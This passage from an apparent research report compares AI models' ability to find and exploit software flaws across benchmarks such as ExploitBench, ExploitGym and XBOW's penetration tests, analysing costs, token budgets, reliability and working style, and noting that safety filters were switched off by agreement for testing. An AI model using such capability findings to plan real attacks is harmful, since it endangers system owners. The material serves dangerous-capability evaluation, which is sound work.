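| Mythos Preview, with reminders | 9.90 | 16 | $36,428 | $2,277 |
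| GPT-5.5, uniform scaffold | 3.76 | 1 | $6,322 | $6,322 |
| GPT-5.5, with reminders | 4.44 | 0 | $8,224 | – |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 4.30 | 1 | $1,255 | $1,255 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex with reminders | 5.51 | 2 | $3,075 | $1,538 |

The set of runs that cost $36,428 came to $2,277 per flaw. Dividing that total by the widely reported 21 flaws gives $1,735, which is too low because the 21 flaws came from two sets of runs. Lee and Brumley had to estimate the dollar costs for Mythos Preview because the model had no ordinary public price.

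Without reminders, the cost per flaw was $1,394 for Mythos Preview and $1,255 for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but these close figures don't show that the models offer similar value, because GPT-5.5's depends on a single success. In the Codex runs with reminders, one fewer success would have doubled the cost per flaw to $3,075, and one more would have cut it to $1,025.

The comparison also mixes scaffolds. Codex reduced GPT-5.5's cost per run by about four fifths, while Mythos Preview was never run in Anthropic's Claude Code on this benchmark. When both models used the same scaffold, GPT-5.5 cost $6,322 for its one top-tier flaw, more than four times as much as Mythos Preview, and it didn't complete the exploit.

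More importantly, an average cost doesn't account for the flaws that a model never exploited. GPT-5.5 had already tried all 41 flaws three times for its $3,075, so spending more would mean retrying the 39 on which it had failed. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI could close the gap with more computing power, and $25,083 would be enough to repeat the whole set of Codex runs with reminders about eight times. How much those repeats would help depends on how many failures were bad luck. Nobody has published that experiment, but many runs ended with turns to spare, which makes a large improvement less likely.

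GPT-5.5 exploited the easiest flaw for less money than Mythos Preview. Its successful Codex run cost $17.80, while Mythos Preview succeeded in all three of its runs at an estimated median of $43. On these figures, GPT-5.5 is the better choice for an easy exploit, but it may not be able to produce a harder one at any of the prices tested.

### ExploitGym and the effect of defences

ExploitGym covers far more software flaws than ExploitBench but counts only complete exploits. Of its 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary applications, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Wang and colleagues first ran each model once on every task with standard defences switched off. They then switched the defences on and reran only the tasks each model had solved. The defences include placing programs at unpredictable memory addresses and, for V8, the sandbox.

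Each model ran in a coding scaffold, usually its developer's own. The companies let the researchers switch off the safety filters. The last column is the average cost per task multiplied by 898 and divided by the number of successes, so it includes the cost of failures.

| Model | Solved, defences off | Still solved, defences on | Average cost per task | Cost per success, defences off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
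| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | $3.40 | $436 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

A model that costs less per task can cost more per successful exploit. GLM-5.1 cost less than a fifth as much as GPT-5.5 per task but more than five times as much per success. Opus 4.7 cost a third as much per success as Opus 4.6 because it spent less time on each task, an average of 14 minutes compared with 67, and often gave up early after concluding that the flaw was impossible to exploit. It also solved fewer than half as many tasks.

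Defences widened the gap between the two leading models. On V8, Mythos Preview solved 38 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 27 with the defences off, compared with 17 and 3 with them on. This helps explain why Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is much larger on ExploitBench, where the defences are always on. The two benchmarks use different vulnerabilities, scaffolds and grading, so their agreement on this point is stronger evidence than either result alone.

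The V8 ranking reverses on the Linux kernel. With the defences off, GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks and Mythos Preview solved 12. With them on, GPT-5.5 solved 8 and Mythos Preview solved 3, but these counts are minimums because the researchers didn't retry tasks that a model had failed with the defences off. Wang and colleagues consider kernel exploitation an especially important sign of advanced ability, because the kernel's memory is hard to predict and a failed attempt gives little information about what went wrong.

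Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks. Mythos Preview alone solved another 56, and GPT-5.5 alone solved another 26. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use different strategies. But each model had only one attempt per task, and two runs of the same model would also solve somewhat different tasks. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

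The result also depends on what counts as success. A run counts only if the agent exploited the flaw named in the task, but agents often captured the flag through a different flaw, usually a more powerful one nearby. If every captured flag is counted, the two models are almost level, with 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. The stricter count is more useful to a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is, but the looser count may describe the threat better, because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

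Time limits affected the ranking less than these rules did. Wang and colleagues also gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six hours per task instead of two. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and then almost stopped improving, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours.

Cheng and colleagues write that all the models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. That file is unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's lead of 157 to 15 over Opus 4.6, but it could have contributed to the smaller lead over GPT-5.5. Anthropic itself ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

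With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit. The filters blocked 88% of its runs before it used any tools. The table therefore shows what a customer with approved access could obtain.

### Recently patched flaws

Both benchmarks use flaws that have been public for some time, so a model's training data might have included information about them. ExploitBench includes some with no published exploit, which makes pure recall less likely, but Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled it out. Using newer flaws reduces this problem. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Anthropic's models on 18 recent fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 to the Windows kernel. All the Windows flaws postdate the models' training data. Anthropic produced these figures itself, and they cover no other company's models.

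For Firefox, the agent received the fix and compiled versions of the JavaScript engine from before and after it. The first task was to crash only the older version. Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 of the 18 flaws and Opus 4.8 on 11. The second task was to turn a crash into a working exploit, starting from an input that already triggered the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on eight, Opus 4.8 on two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on one each. The engine ran on its own, so a successful exploit did not take over a complete browser.

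Windows was harder because its source code isn't public, so the agent had to work from compiled files and automatic reconstructions of the code. An exploit counted if it gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Opus 4.8 crashed the system using 15 of the 21 flaws and Mythos Preview using 18, but Mythos Preview produced all eight exploits. If the two models were equally capable, the chance of one model producing all eight would be one in 128.

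Crashes were also much cheaper than exploits. Xiao and colleagues put the cost of the 18 Windows crashes at roughly $2,200, or $122 each, and the cost of the eight exploits at $15,700, or about $1,960 each. The cost per exploit is in the same range as the $1,394 on ExploitBench, but the tasks and budgets differ too much for the similarity to mean much.

The Firefox study provides some of the best evidence on reliability. Xiao and colleagues gave each of three models 50 attempts per flaw to trigger a crash using the 18 flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. Best-of-three results understate such differences, because a model that succeeds half the time on a flaw has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The test covered only crashes, so it doesn't show how reliably any model completes an exploit.

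Cheng and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They chose 12 contracts that attackers had robbed in 2026, gave each model eight attempts at each, and added up the simulated thefts. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best Anthropic model. The number of contracts exploited is a better measure of skill than the dollar total, because a few rich contracts make up most of the total and a single extra success can produce a large lead.

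### Hints and smaller models

Brumley writes in his Bugcrowd article that he created ExploitBench because some articles described Mythos Preview as the end of human application security and others called it overhyped. One sceptical argument is that smaller, cheaper models can match the large ones if someone shows them the relevant code and tells them what to look for. If so, much of the apparent difference between models may come from the help they received.

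Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit for a known one. Sceptics of Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities have a better case on finding flaws than on developing exploits. ExploitBench gives every model the official fix, which shows where the faulty lines are, and with that help all nine models reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. On this lowest tier, Claude Haiku 4.5, at 81 cents per run, did almost as well as Mythos Preview, at an estimated $204.

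The same hint helped far less with the rest of the task. Haiku 4.5 triggered five flaws but did not gain control over memory on any of them. ExploitGym withholds the fix by default but supplies an input that triggers the flaw. Even with that input, GLM-5.1 solved 4 tasks, while Mythos Preview solved 157. In the Firefox study, the models also began the exploit stage with a triggering input, and the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 was larger at that stage than at the crash stage.

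Models therefore still differ in how well they exploit a flaw, even when they are shown where it is. Advice at each later step might help a smaller model much more, but none of these studies tested that. Someone who can give good advice at every step already has much of the expertise that the benchmark measures, so a success with that help would be weaker evidence of the model's own ability.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that finding and remembering the relevant context is part of a long task. The faulty lines in a real target aren't marked, so the agent has to search a large program, reject code that looks suspicious but is harmless, and remember what it has already ruled out. A test that shows the model only the vulnerable code can't measure how many false alarms the model would raise elsewhere. On a network, the agent also has to discover passwords and machines.

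This reply is weaker where ordinary software can take over the search. A scaffold could give a small model one file at a time, store its findings and send the promising ones to a larger model. If that worked cheaply, an attacker would care little that the small model couldn't have managed alone. The sceptics may therefore be right that finding flaws doesn't require the largest models, but the evidence from spring 2026 is against them on exploitation.

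Evaluators could use ExploitGym to test the remaining disagreement directly, because they can provide or withhold the fix, the description and the triggering input separately. If a small model came close to a large one when given all three but fell behind as they were removed, the ability to find context would explain much of the difference. If the gap stayed about the same, skill at building the exploit would be the more likely explanation.

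## Experiments that vary how much a model may compute

When a model fails under a fixed token budget, the score alone can't show whether it lacked the skill or ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by setting very high budgets and recording how many tokens each success took. Their cyber data cover ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and five models on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million. Each model attempted each task five times. The agents received feedback on whether they had completed the task, but not on partial progress.

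All ten models come from OpenAI or Anthropic. The oldest is OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and the newest is the later version of Mythos Preview, from April 2026. AISI had already collected the cyber results for other studies. The researchers reused those results and ran new experiments only in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, so some analyses omit the cyber tasks.

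On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts within a run raised success by 25.2 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. There is no such comparison for the cyber tasks, where every agent received feedback. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that an attacker can usually tell when an exploit has worked, so giving agents this feedback is fairly realistic.

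### How to read success against budget

For each successful run, the researchers note how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The cumulative curve *S*(*t*) is the share of all runs that had succeeded by the time they had used *t* tokens:

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *sᵢ* · **1**(*κᵢ* ≤ *t*)

*N* is the number of runs. For each run *i*, *sᵢ* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *κᵢ* is the number of tokens it had used when it succeeded. The last term is 1 if *t* is at least *κᵢ* and 0 otherwise.

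If an agent succeeds in three of five runs, after 1 million, 4 million and 30 million tokens, then *S* is 20% at 2 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. For The Last Ones, the curve instead shows the average share of the 32 steps completed.

One set of long runs also gives a score for every smaller budget. This assumes that an agent would work the same way under a tighter limit, which may not be true if it knows the limit and hurries.

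The curve can never fall, so its slope matters more than the fact that it rises. Researchers usually plot budgets on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same width. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

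### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues measure each curve's slope over the last doubling of tokens before the cap, in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and call the curve flat if the slope is below one point. On the short tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million.

On the short tasks, a model counts as "still improving" if as few as two of its 355 runs (five on each of 71 tasks) succeed in the second half of the budget. The result shows that every model had some late successes, but it doesn't show that doubling the budget again would have changed the scores much.

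The same rule is much stricter on the range, where one more step in one run would count as improvement. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, have flat curves, so neither can have completed another step in any run after 50 million tokens.

These were the oldest and the newest of the five models, and McFadyen and colleagues think they stopped improving for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 probably reached the limit of its abilities early in the chain, so extra tokens only led to more failed attempts. Mythos Preview's curve flattened near the top because runs that complete all 32 steps can't progress any further.

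But Mythos Preview's average stayed below 32, so at least one of its runs got stuck before the end. Its flat curve averages finished runs with stuck ones, and a larger budget might not have helped the stuck ones finish.

### What a small budget hides

Models solved about 8% of AISI's short tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens. No model finished the range The Last Ones with less than 30 million, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the range.

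A low token cap hurts performance on the longest tasks first. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person takes with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task. Token use grew roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend.

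A low cap also makes models look more alike than they are. On the short tasks, newer models nearly always had higher success at 50 million tokens than older ones, and their scores rose faster once they had begun to solve tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.94 for both patterns, where 1 means two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Newer models also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets, but that correlation was only 0.36.

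The choice of token budget also changes estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI tracks progress with an 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Among models released over the previous year, the trend at the leading edge was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

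For the strongest models, AISI estimates that the same change lengthens the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI kept the lower cap when it tracked the trend over time because, without it, the newest models succeeded so often that their horizons could not be calculated. A low cap can therefore be useful for tracking progress on an easy test, but it gives a poor estimate of what a model could do with more resources.

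Long runs on short tasks are not very expensive. In the study with Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so all 355 runs for one model would cost about $3,550. Irregular suggests choosing the limit by calculating the cost per success at several budgets. This cost is high when the budget is too small for any run to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens mainly prolong runs that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for an evaluator who wants value for money, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do needs a larger budget.

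### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens to solve them. McFadyen and colleagues measure these improvements separately. The table gives their results for the 71 short cyber tasks.

| Measure | Definition | Coefficient | Estimated change from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
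| Reach | Share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs | +0.488 | 49 percentage points higher |
| Reliability | Share of runs that succeed on a task within the model's reach | +0.218 | 22 percentage points higher |
| Efficiency | Output tokens used to solve a task within the model's reach | −0.599 | About 75% fewer tokens |

The coefficients come from regressions, which fit a line through the results of all ten models while adjusting for task difficulty. The researchers rescale release dates so that one unit of "model generation" covers the whole year from the oldest model, o3, to the newest, Mythos Preview. The improvement from one release to the next is normally much smaller than the improvement over that year.

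The efficiency coefficient applies to the base-10 logarithm of the output token count. Since 10^−0.599 is about 0.25, the newest model needs an estimated quarter of the output tokens that the oldest needs. This count excludes the text a model reads.

An increase of 49 points in reach equals about 35 of the 71 tasks. The increase in reliability is larger than it may look, because a task counts as within reach only if the model succeeds in at least two of five runs, so reliability on such a task can only range from 40% to 100%.

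Reach and reliability partly overlap. A model with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs, and at a true rate of 50% the chance rises to 81%. A model that becomes more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally will therefore also appear to extend its reach. More runs per task would reduce this overlap.

The efficiency comparison includes harder tasks for newer models, because they solved some that older models never did. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation using only the 27 tasks that every model could solve. The coefficient was −0.396, meaning that newer models used about 60% fewer tokens even on the same tasks.

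The saving is probably larger on harder tasks. All 27 shared tasks are easy, and the saving on them is smaller than on the full set. The difficulty term in the regression also seems to support this. The term is positive, and higher values in the equation mean easier tasks, so savings are smaller on easier tasks. The appendix describes the term as showing larger savings on easy tasks, but this appears to be a mistake. The researchers don't base their conclusions on this term because its estimates were unstable across benchmarks.

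### More successes with less text

Newer models solve more of the short cyber tasks, solve them more often and write less in doing so. A buyer or evaluator comparing an old model with a new one therefore needn't assume that the more precise model is slower.

AISI estimates that six of its short tasks would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six in every run, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth in every run once AISI removed the cap.

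But token counts don't show how the models worked. A model can use fewer tokens by making fewer mistakes, reasoning more briefly or putting more work into each command. Two agents might write the same amount of text, one in fifty short commands and the other in five long scripts. The efficiency measure also ignores failed runs, so it can't show whether a model stops early or uses millions of tokens on an approach that won't work.

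AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Averages don't show these setbacks, so someone who cares about one type of task should test it directly.

The regression also can't separate the effect of time from differences between companies. Six of the ten models come from OpenAI, including the two oldest, while the newest is Anthropic's. Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date and is at the end of the scale, where a single model most affects a fitted line. Leaving it out might reduce all three coefficients, but the researchers don't report that calculation.

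All the models ran in a simple scaffold, which makes them easier to compare but may not produce each model's best performance. AISI and Irregular could not say exactly how much of the benefit from large budgets came from the scaffold rather than the model. Older models gained less than newer ones in the same type of scaffold, so the model must account for some of the benefit.

This analysis excludes The Last Ones because it is a single task, and reach can't be measured on one task. The results therefore don't establish that newer models also use fewer tokens on a long attack chain, where a model might save tokens on each step but use up the savings looking for information it has lost.

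### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 50 million tokens can spend them on one long run or divide them among several shorter ones. If each short run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

Suppose a run with 50 million tokens succeeds 60% of the time, and a run with 10 million succeeds 15% of the time. Five short runs use the same total budget and have a 56% chance of at least one success, so the long run is slightly better. If the short run's success rate were 20%, five of them would have a 67% chance and would be better. The two options are equal when the short run's success rate is about 17%.

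The formula is only valid for one task at a time. If a model succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average success rate is 20%. Five runs per task would solve 46% of the tasks, but applying the formula to the average would give 67%, so evaluators estimate the chance of solving each task within the given number of runs and then average those chances.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. The table gives the average success rates of six models at each benchmark's cap.

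| Benchmark | Subject | One run | Ten runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

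Splitting the budget helped least on the first three benchmarks. In these, the environment keeps the results of the agent's earlier actions, such as files it has written or programs it has changed, and each new run has to redo that work. The last two benchmarks consist of questions that the model answers without tools, so starting a new run loses very little.

This comparison included no cyber tasks. Capture-the-flag tasks and ranges resemble the first three benchmarks, so splitting the budget would probably bring a small benefit, and might hurt on a range that no model finishes with less than 30 million tokens. The researchers have the data to check this for the short tasks, but they haven't published the result.

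On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting one long run into shorter ones. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Newer models seem to recover better from their mistakes, which makes starting again less useful, but six models are too few for a firm conclusion.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a limit to this advantage. In tests of four agent systems on four non-cyber benchmarks, long sessions first improved faster than a series of independent attempts would have, but later fell behind. On such tasks, it is best to let each run continue until its progress slows to that point, then start another. The point differed between systems and tasks, so an evaluator would have to measure it separately for cyber work.

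There is some direct evidence on exploits. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave a small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, a browser task from ExploitBench and let each agent work for 12 hours. A single agent demonstrated 3.75 of the 16 capabilities on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75. If scores follow a normal distribution, which fitted this task well, the expected best score among *N* agents is

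*μ* + *σa_N*

where *μ* is the average, *σ* is the standard deviation, and *a_N* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. With ten agents, *a_N* is about 1.54 and the expected best score is 4.9. With 100 agents, the values are 2.51 and 5.6. Ten times as much computing therefore adds less than one capability.

Ten agents that shared their findings through a forum averaged 5.4, almost as high as the best of 100 agents working alone. Repeated attempts by a weak model seem to be a poor substitute for ability on this task, and extra agents help more when they share discoveries than when they work separately. The study used only one exploit task, so the size of the benefit may differ on others.

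Repeated runs also require that the attacker can start again. Wei and colleagues found that more attempts and longer runs each helped an older open-weight model on capture-the-flag tasks, with diminishing returns. Some of the model's runs got stuck repeating the same command, which restarting can fix but a larger budget often can't. But Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from targets that keep a record of what has happened.

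A company network belongs to the second group. Failed logins may lock an account, and suspicious activity may lead to closer monitoring, so a second attempt starts under worse conditions than the first. An evaluator can restore a simulated network after every run, but an attacker can't restore a real one. The success rate of a single run is therefore a better guide to attacks on live networks than the chance of at least one success in ten runs. An attacker developing an exploit on a private copy of a browser, however, can try as often as the budget allows.

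## Comparisons by security firms: small precise actions or fast broad trial

Companies that sell automated penetration testing provide the most direct evidence on whether models work by small, precise actions or fast, broad trial. Their software attacks a customer's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. These companies can run different models in the same product and compare how each one works.

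These companies have a commercial interest in the results. AI developers gave some of them access to unreleased models. The companies publish charts and selected percentages but little raw data. XBOW, whose comparisons are the most detailed, praised GPT-5.5 in April 2026 after testing it early. Six weeks later, *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) announced that the model was part of the company's product.

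### Two versions of Claude Opus

XBOW builds its test from open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities. It keeps each application at the vulnerable version and runs its own agent against that version, changing only the model. According to *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), a case counts as solved only if the system finds a validated way to act on the vulnerability within 80 actions. An action can be a single shell command or a whole Python script.

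Ziegler (2026) reports in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* that Opus 4.7 found noticeably fewer vulnerabilities than earlier models within a fixed number of actions. This was because Opus 4.7 took smaller, more targeted actions, while Opus 4.6 wrote long scripts that tried several things at once. For the same number of tokens, however, Opus 4.7 got further. It also solved more cases in the same execution time (the time the computer spends running the model's commands).

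Execution time excludes the time the model spends writing. Ziegler could not compare writing time fairly because XBOW had a pre-release version of Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't establish which model would finish sooner in total elapsed time.

Opus 4.7 was also more precise at locating buttons on a screen. XBOW showed models 200 cases from real login pages and asked for the exact position of a small button. Opus 4.7 got 98.5% right and Opus 4.6 got 54.5%. This accuracy helps an agent log in to a website, but the test measures how well a model reads a screen, not how much it puts into one command.

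### How the limit changes the ranking

A hypothetical example shows why the two versions of Opus changed places. Model A solves a task in 60 small actions, and model B solves it in 25 large ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions needed | 60 | 25 |
| Tokens written per action | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens written in total | 120,000 | 250,000 |
| Earlier text reread in total | 3.54 million | 3.00 million |

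Only B solves the task within 40 actions, while only A solves it within 200,000 written tokens. The choice of limit can change which model succeeds whenever A needs more actions than B but writes fewer tokens in total. Here A needs 2.4 times as many actions, but each of B's actions is five times as long. Both models would finish within XBOW's limit of 80 actions, so a generous limit can also hide the difference between them.

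As the last row of the table shows, a comparison by tokens also depends on whether rereading counts. A model that takes more turns rereads its history more often. Even if the history contains only the model's own writing, A processes 3.66 million tokens in total and B 3.25 million. A limit of 3.5 million processed tokens would favour B again. Ziegler compares the two versions of Opus by "total tokens consumed" but doesn't specify whether that includes rereading.

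Cost depends on the same detail. Model providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes. In the example, A is cheaper than B only if the price of reading is less than about 24% of the price of writing.

Some testers limit time instead, which doesn't in itself penalize small actions. *Pentest Tests* (2026) gives each agent 15 minutes to obtain a secret key from a badly configured Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that runs software in containers).

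### Why small actions can save tokens

Suppose an agent has five equally plausible guesses about where a weakness lies, and exactly one is right. An agent that tries them one at a time needs three actions on average, while one that writes a script to try all five needs a single action but always writes five attempts. The first agent therefore takes three times as many actions on average but writes 40% less. Ziegler found this pattern with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6.

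Other scripts contain steps that depend on each other, so one mistake can ruin the rest. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, the whole script has a 59% chance of working on the first try. An agent that rewrites the script after every failure writes about 8.5 steps on average before it succeeds. An agent that checks each step before writing the next writes about 5.6. If each step works 98% of the time, the averages are 5.5 and 5.1, so a model that makes few mistakes loses little by writing long scripts.

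*XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) describes GPT-5 combining long sequences of shell commands into a single action. The commands explored the target and, depending on the outcome, carried out the next step of the attack. Most other models attempted less at once, and de Moor and Ziegler thought those models were right to do so because few models could write long scripts without errors.

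GPT-5 needed a median of 17 actions to produce an exploit, compared with 24 for XBOW's previous set-up, which combined Anthropic's Sonnet with Google's Gemini. De Moor and Ziegler interpret the lower number as a more direct route to the exploit. But doing more in each action would also lower the number, so the count alone doesn't show that GPT-5's route was more direct. Action length had the opposite effect eight months later, when shorter actions made Opus 4.7 look weak.

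### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

XBOW's main measure is the miss rate, the share of known vulnerabilities that a model fails to find. The rates below come from *GPT-5.5* (Ziegler, 2026). The last column gives the odds, the number of vulnerabilities found for each one missed.

| Model | Missed | Found per miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 9.0 |

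GPT-5.5 has nearly double the odds of Opus 4.6, though its advantage looks modest in percentage points. XBOW doesn't publish the number of cases behind the rates, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. The figures from different posts also don't match. In August 2025 the company reported a 79% pass rate for GPT-5 on its internal benchmarks, but the 40% miss rate in another post implies a pass rate of 60%. XBOW may have added harder cases or changed the limits between posts. Either way, comparisons between models make sense only within one post.

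Ziegler also looked at how many actions each model took before it found a vulnerability. He concluded that GPT-5.4 had learned to go "faster", finding the same vulnerabilities in fewer actions, and that GPT-5.5 had learned to go "further", finding vulnerabilities that earlier models missed. GPT-5.5 did better without the applications' source code than GPT-5 did with it.

GPT-5.5 needed roughly half as many actions as the next-best model to log in to target systems. It also took about half as long to recognize that a login wouldn't work, for example because the password was wrong. Since logging in has a clear end point, the lower count is harder to attribute to GPT-5.5 doing more in each action, though Ziegler doesn't report how much each action included.

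Mythos Preview's ranking also depended on the choice of unit. Within 80 actions, it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. If XBOW used the same cases for both posts, Opus 4.6's 18% miss rate would put Mythos Preview's at about 10%, level with GPT-5.5. On the chart of success against number of actions, Mythos Preview had a small advantage over GPT-5.5. Ziegler left Opus 4.7 off that chart because Opus 4.7 takes small actions, which made the count less meaningful.

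When he counted output tokens instead, Mythos Preview was clearly ahead. But he also switched from pass rates to odds, which magnify differences between high scores. A rise from 90% to 95% more than doubles the odds, from 9 to 19. Some of the clearer lead may therefore come from the change of scale.

Mythos Preview was no longer the best model when estimated cost was taken into account. Anthropic had indicated a price five times that of an Opus model, and Ziegler found that running a cheaper model for longer could achieve more for less money. He told the news site CyberScoop that cheaper models given more time now overtake the largest ones, whereas half a year earlier an open-source model would have got lost on a long, complex task.

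That advice suits web applications, where GPT-5.5 misses few vulnerabilities. It is less convincing for the browser flaws in ExploitBench, where GPT-5.5 rarely got close to a complete exploit.

### Knowing when to give up

An agent can waste effort on a hopeless idea whether it works in small, careful commands or tries things quickly, so how it decides to change course is a third dimension of working style, beside precision and speed. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) lists this decision among the main demands on an agent, along with handling output from many different tools and keeping a coherent strategy over many steps.

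An agent with good judgement treats each failure as evidence about whether its approach can work. Suppose an approach has an even chance of being workable and, if it is, each attempt succeeds 20% of the time. The first attempt then has a 10% chance of success. Each failure makes the approach less likely to be workable, so the next attempt has about a 5% chance after five failures and about 2% after ten. An agent with an equally promising untried idea should switch well before then. But if it always switched after two failures, it would abandon 64% of workable approaches.

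XBOW collected situations where an agent should give up. GPT-5.5 still sometimes persisted too long, but only half as often as earlier GPT models or Opus. Ziegler suspects that training makes giving up difficult, because developers train models to please their users, who rarely want to hear that a task is hopeless. This is plausible, but XBOW didn't test it.

The examples test only whether a model persists too long, so a model that gave up at the first difficulty would pass all of them. GPT-5.5's low miss rate suggests that it doesn't often quit too early, at least on web applications. Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake in ExploitGym, where it often gave up early, so whether a model persists too long may depend on the task.

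Models from the same company have also erred in both directions. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*, an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, describes how the older Sonnet 3.7 fixated on the last file it had read and tried irrelevant attacks. When Sonnet 4 failed to save a script because a folder was missing, it created the folder but then dropped its plan and tried something else.

A scaffold can control when a model moves on. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) reports 400 runs against one deliberately vulnerable server. Its scaffold told the model to move on when it repeated itself or spent three responses in a row on the same stage of the attack. Such a rule can help a stuck agent, but the score then depends on the rule as well as on the model's judgement.

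### Planning apart from execution

Ethiack, another company that sells automated testing, splits its agent into a "Strategizer", which plans and coordinates, and an "Executor", which explores the target and attempts the exploits. Ethiack's *Strategy is Key* compares seven models from 2026, each run three times on the company's own benchmark: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

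Ethiack scores reports of vulnerabilities, so its terms need defining. Precision (*P*) is the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real, and recall (*R*) is the share of real ones that the agent reports. Precision in this sense has nothing to do with small actions. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

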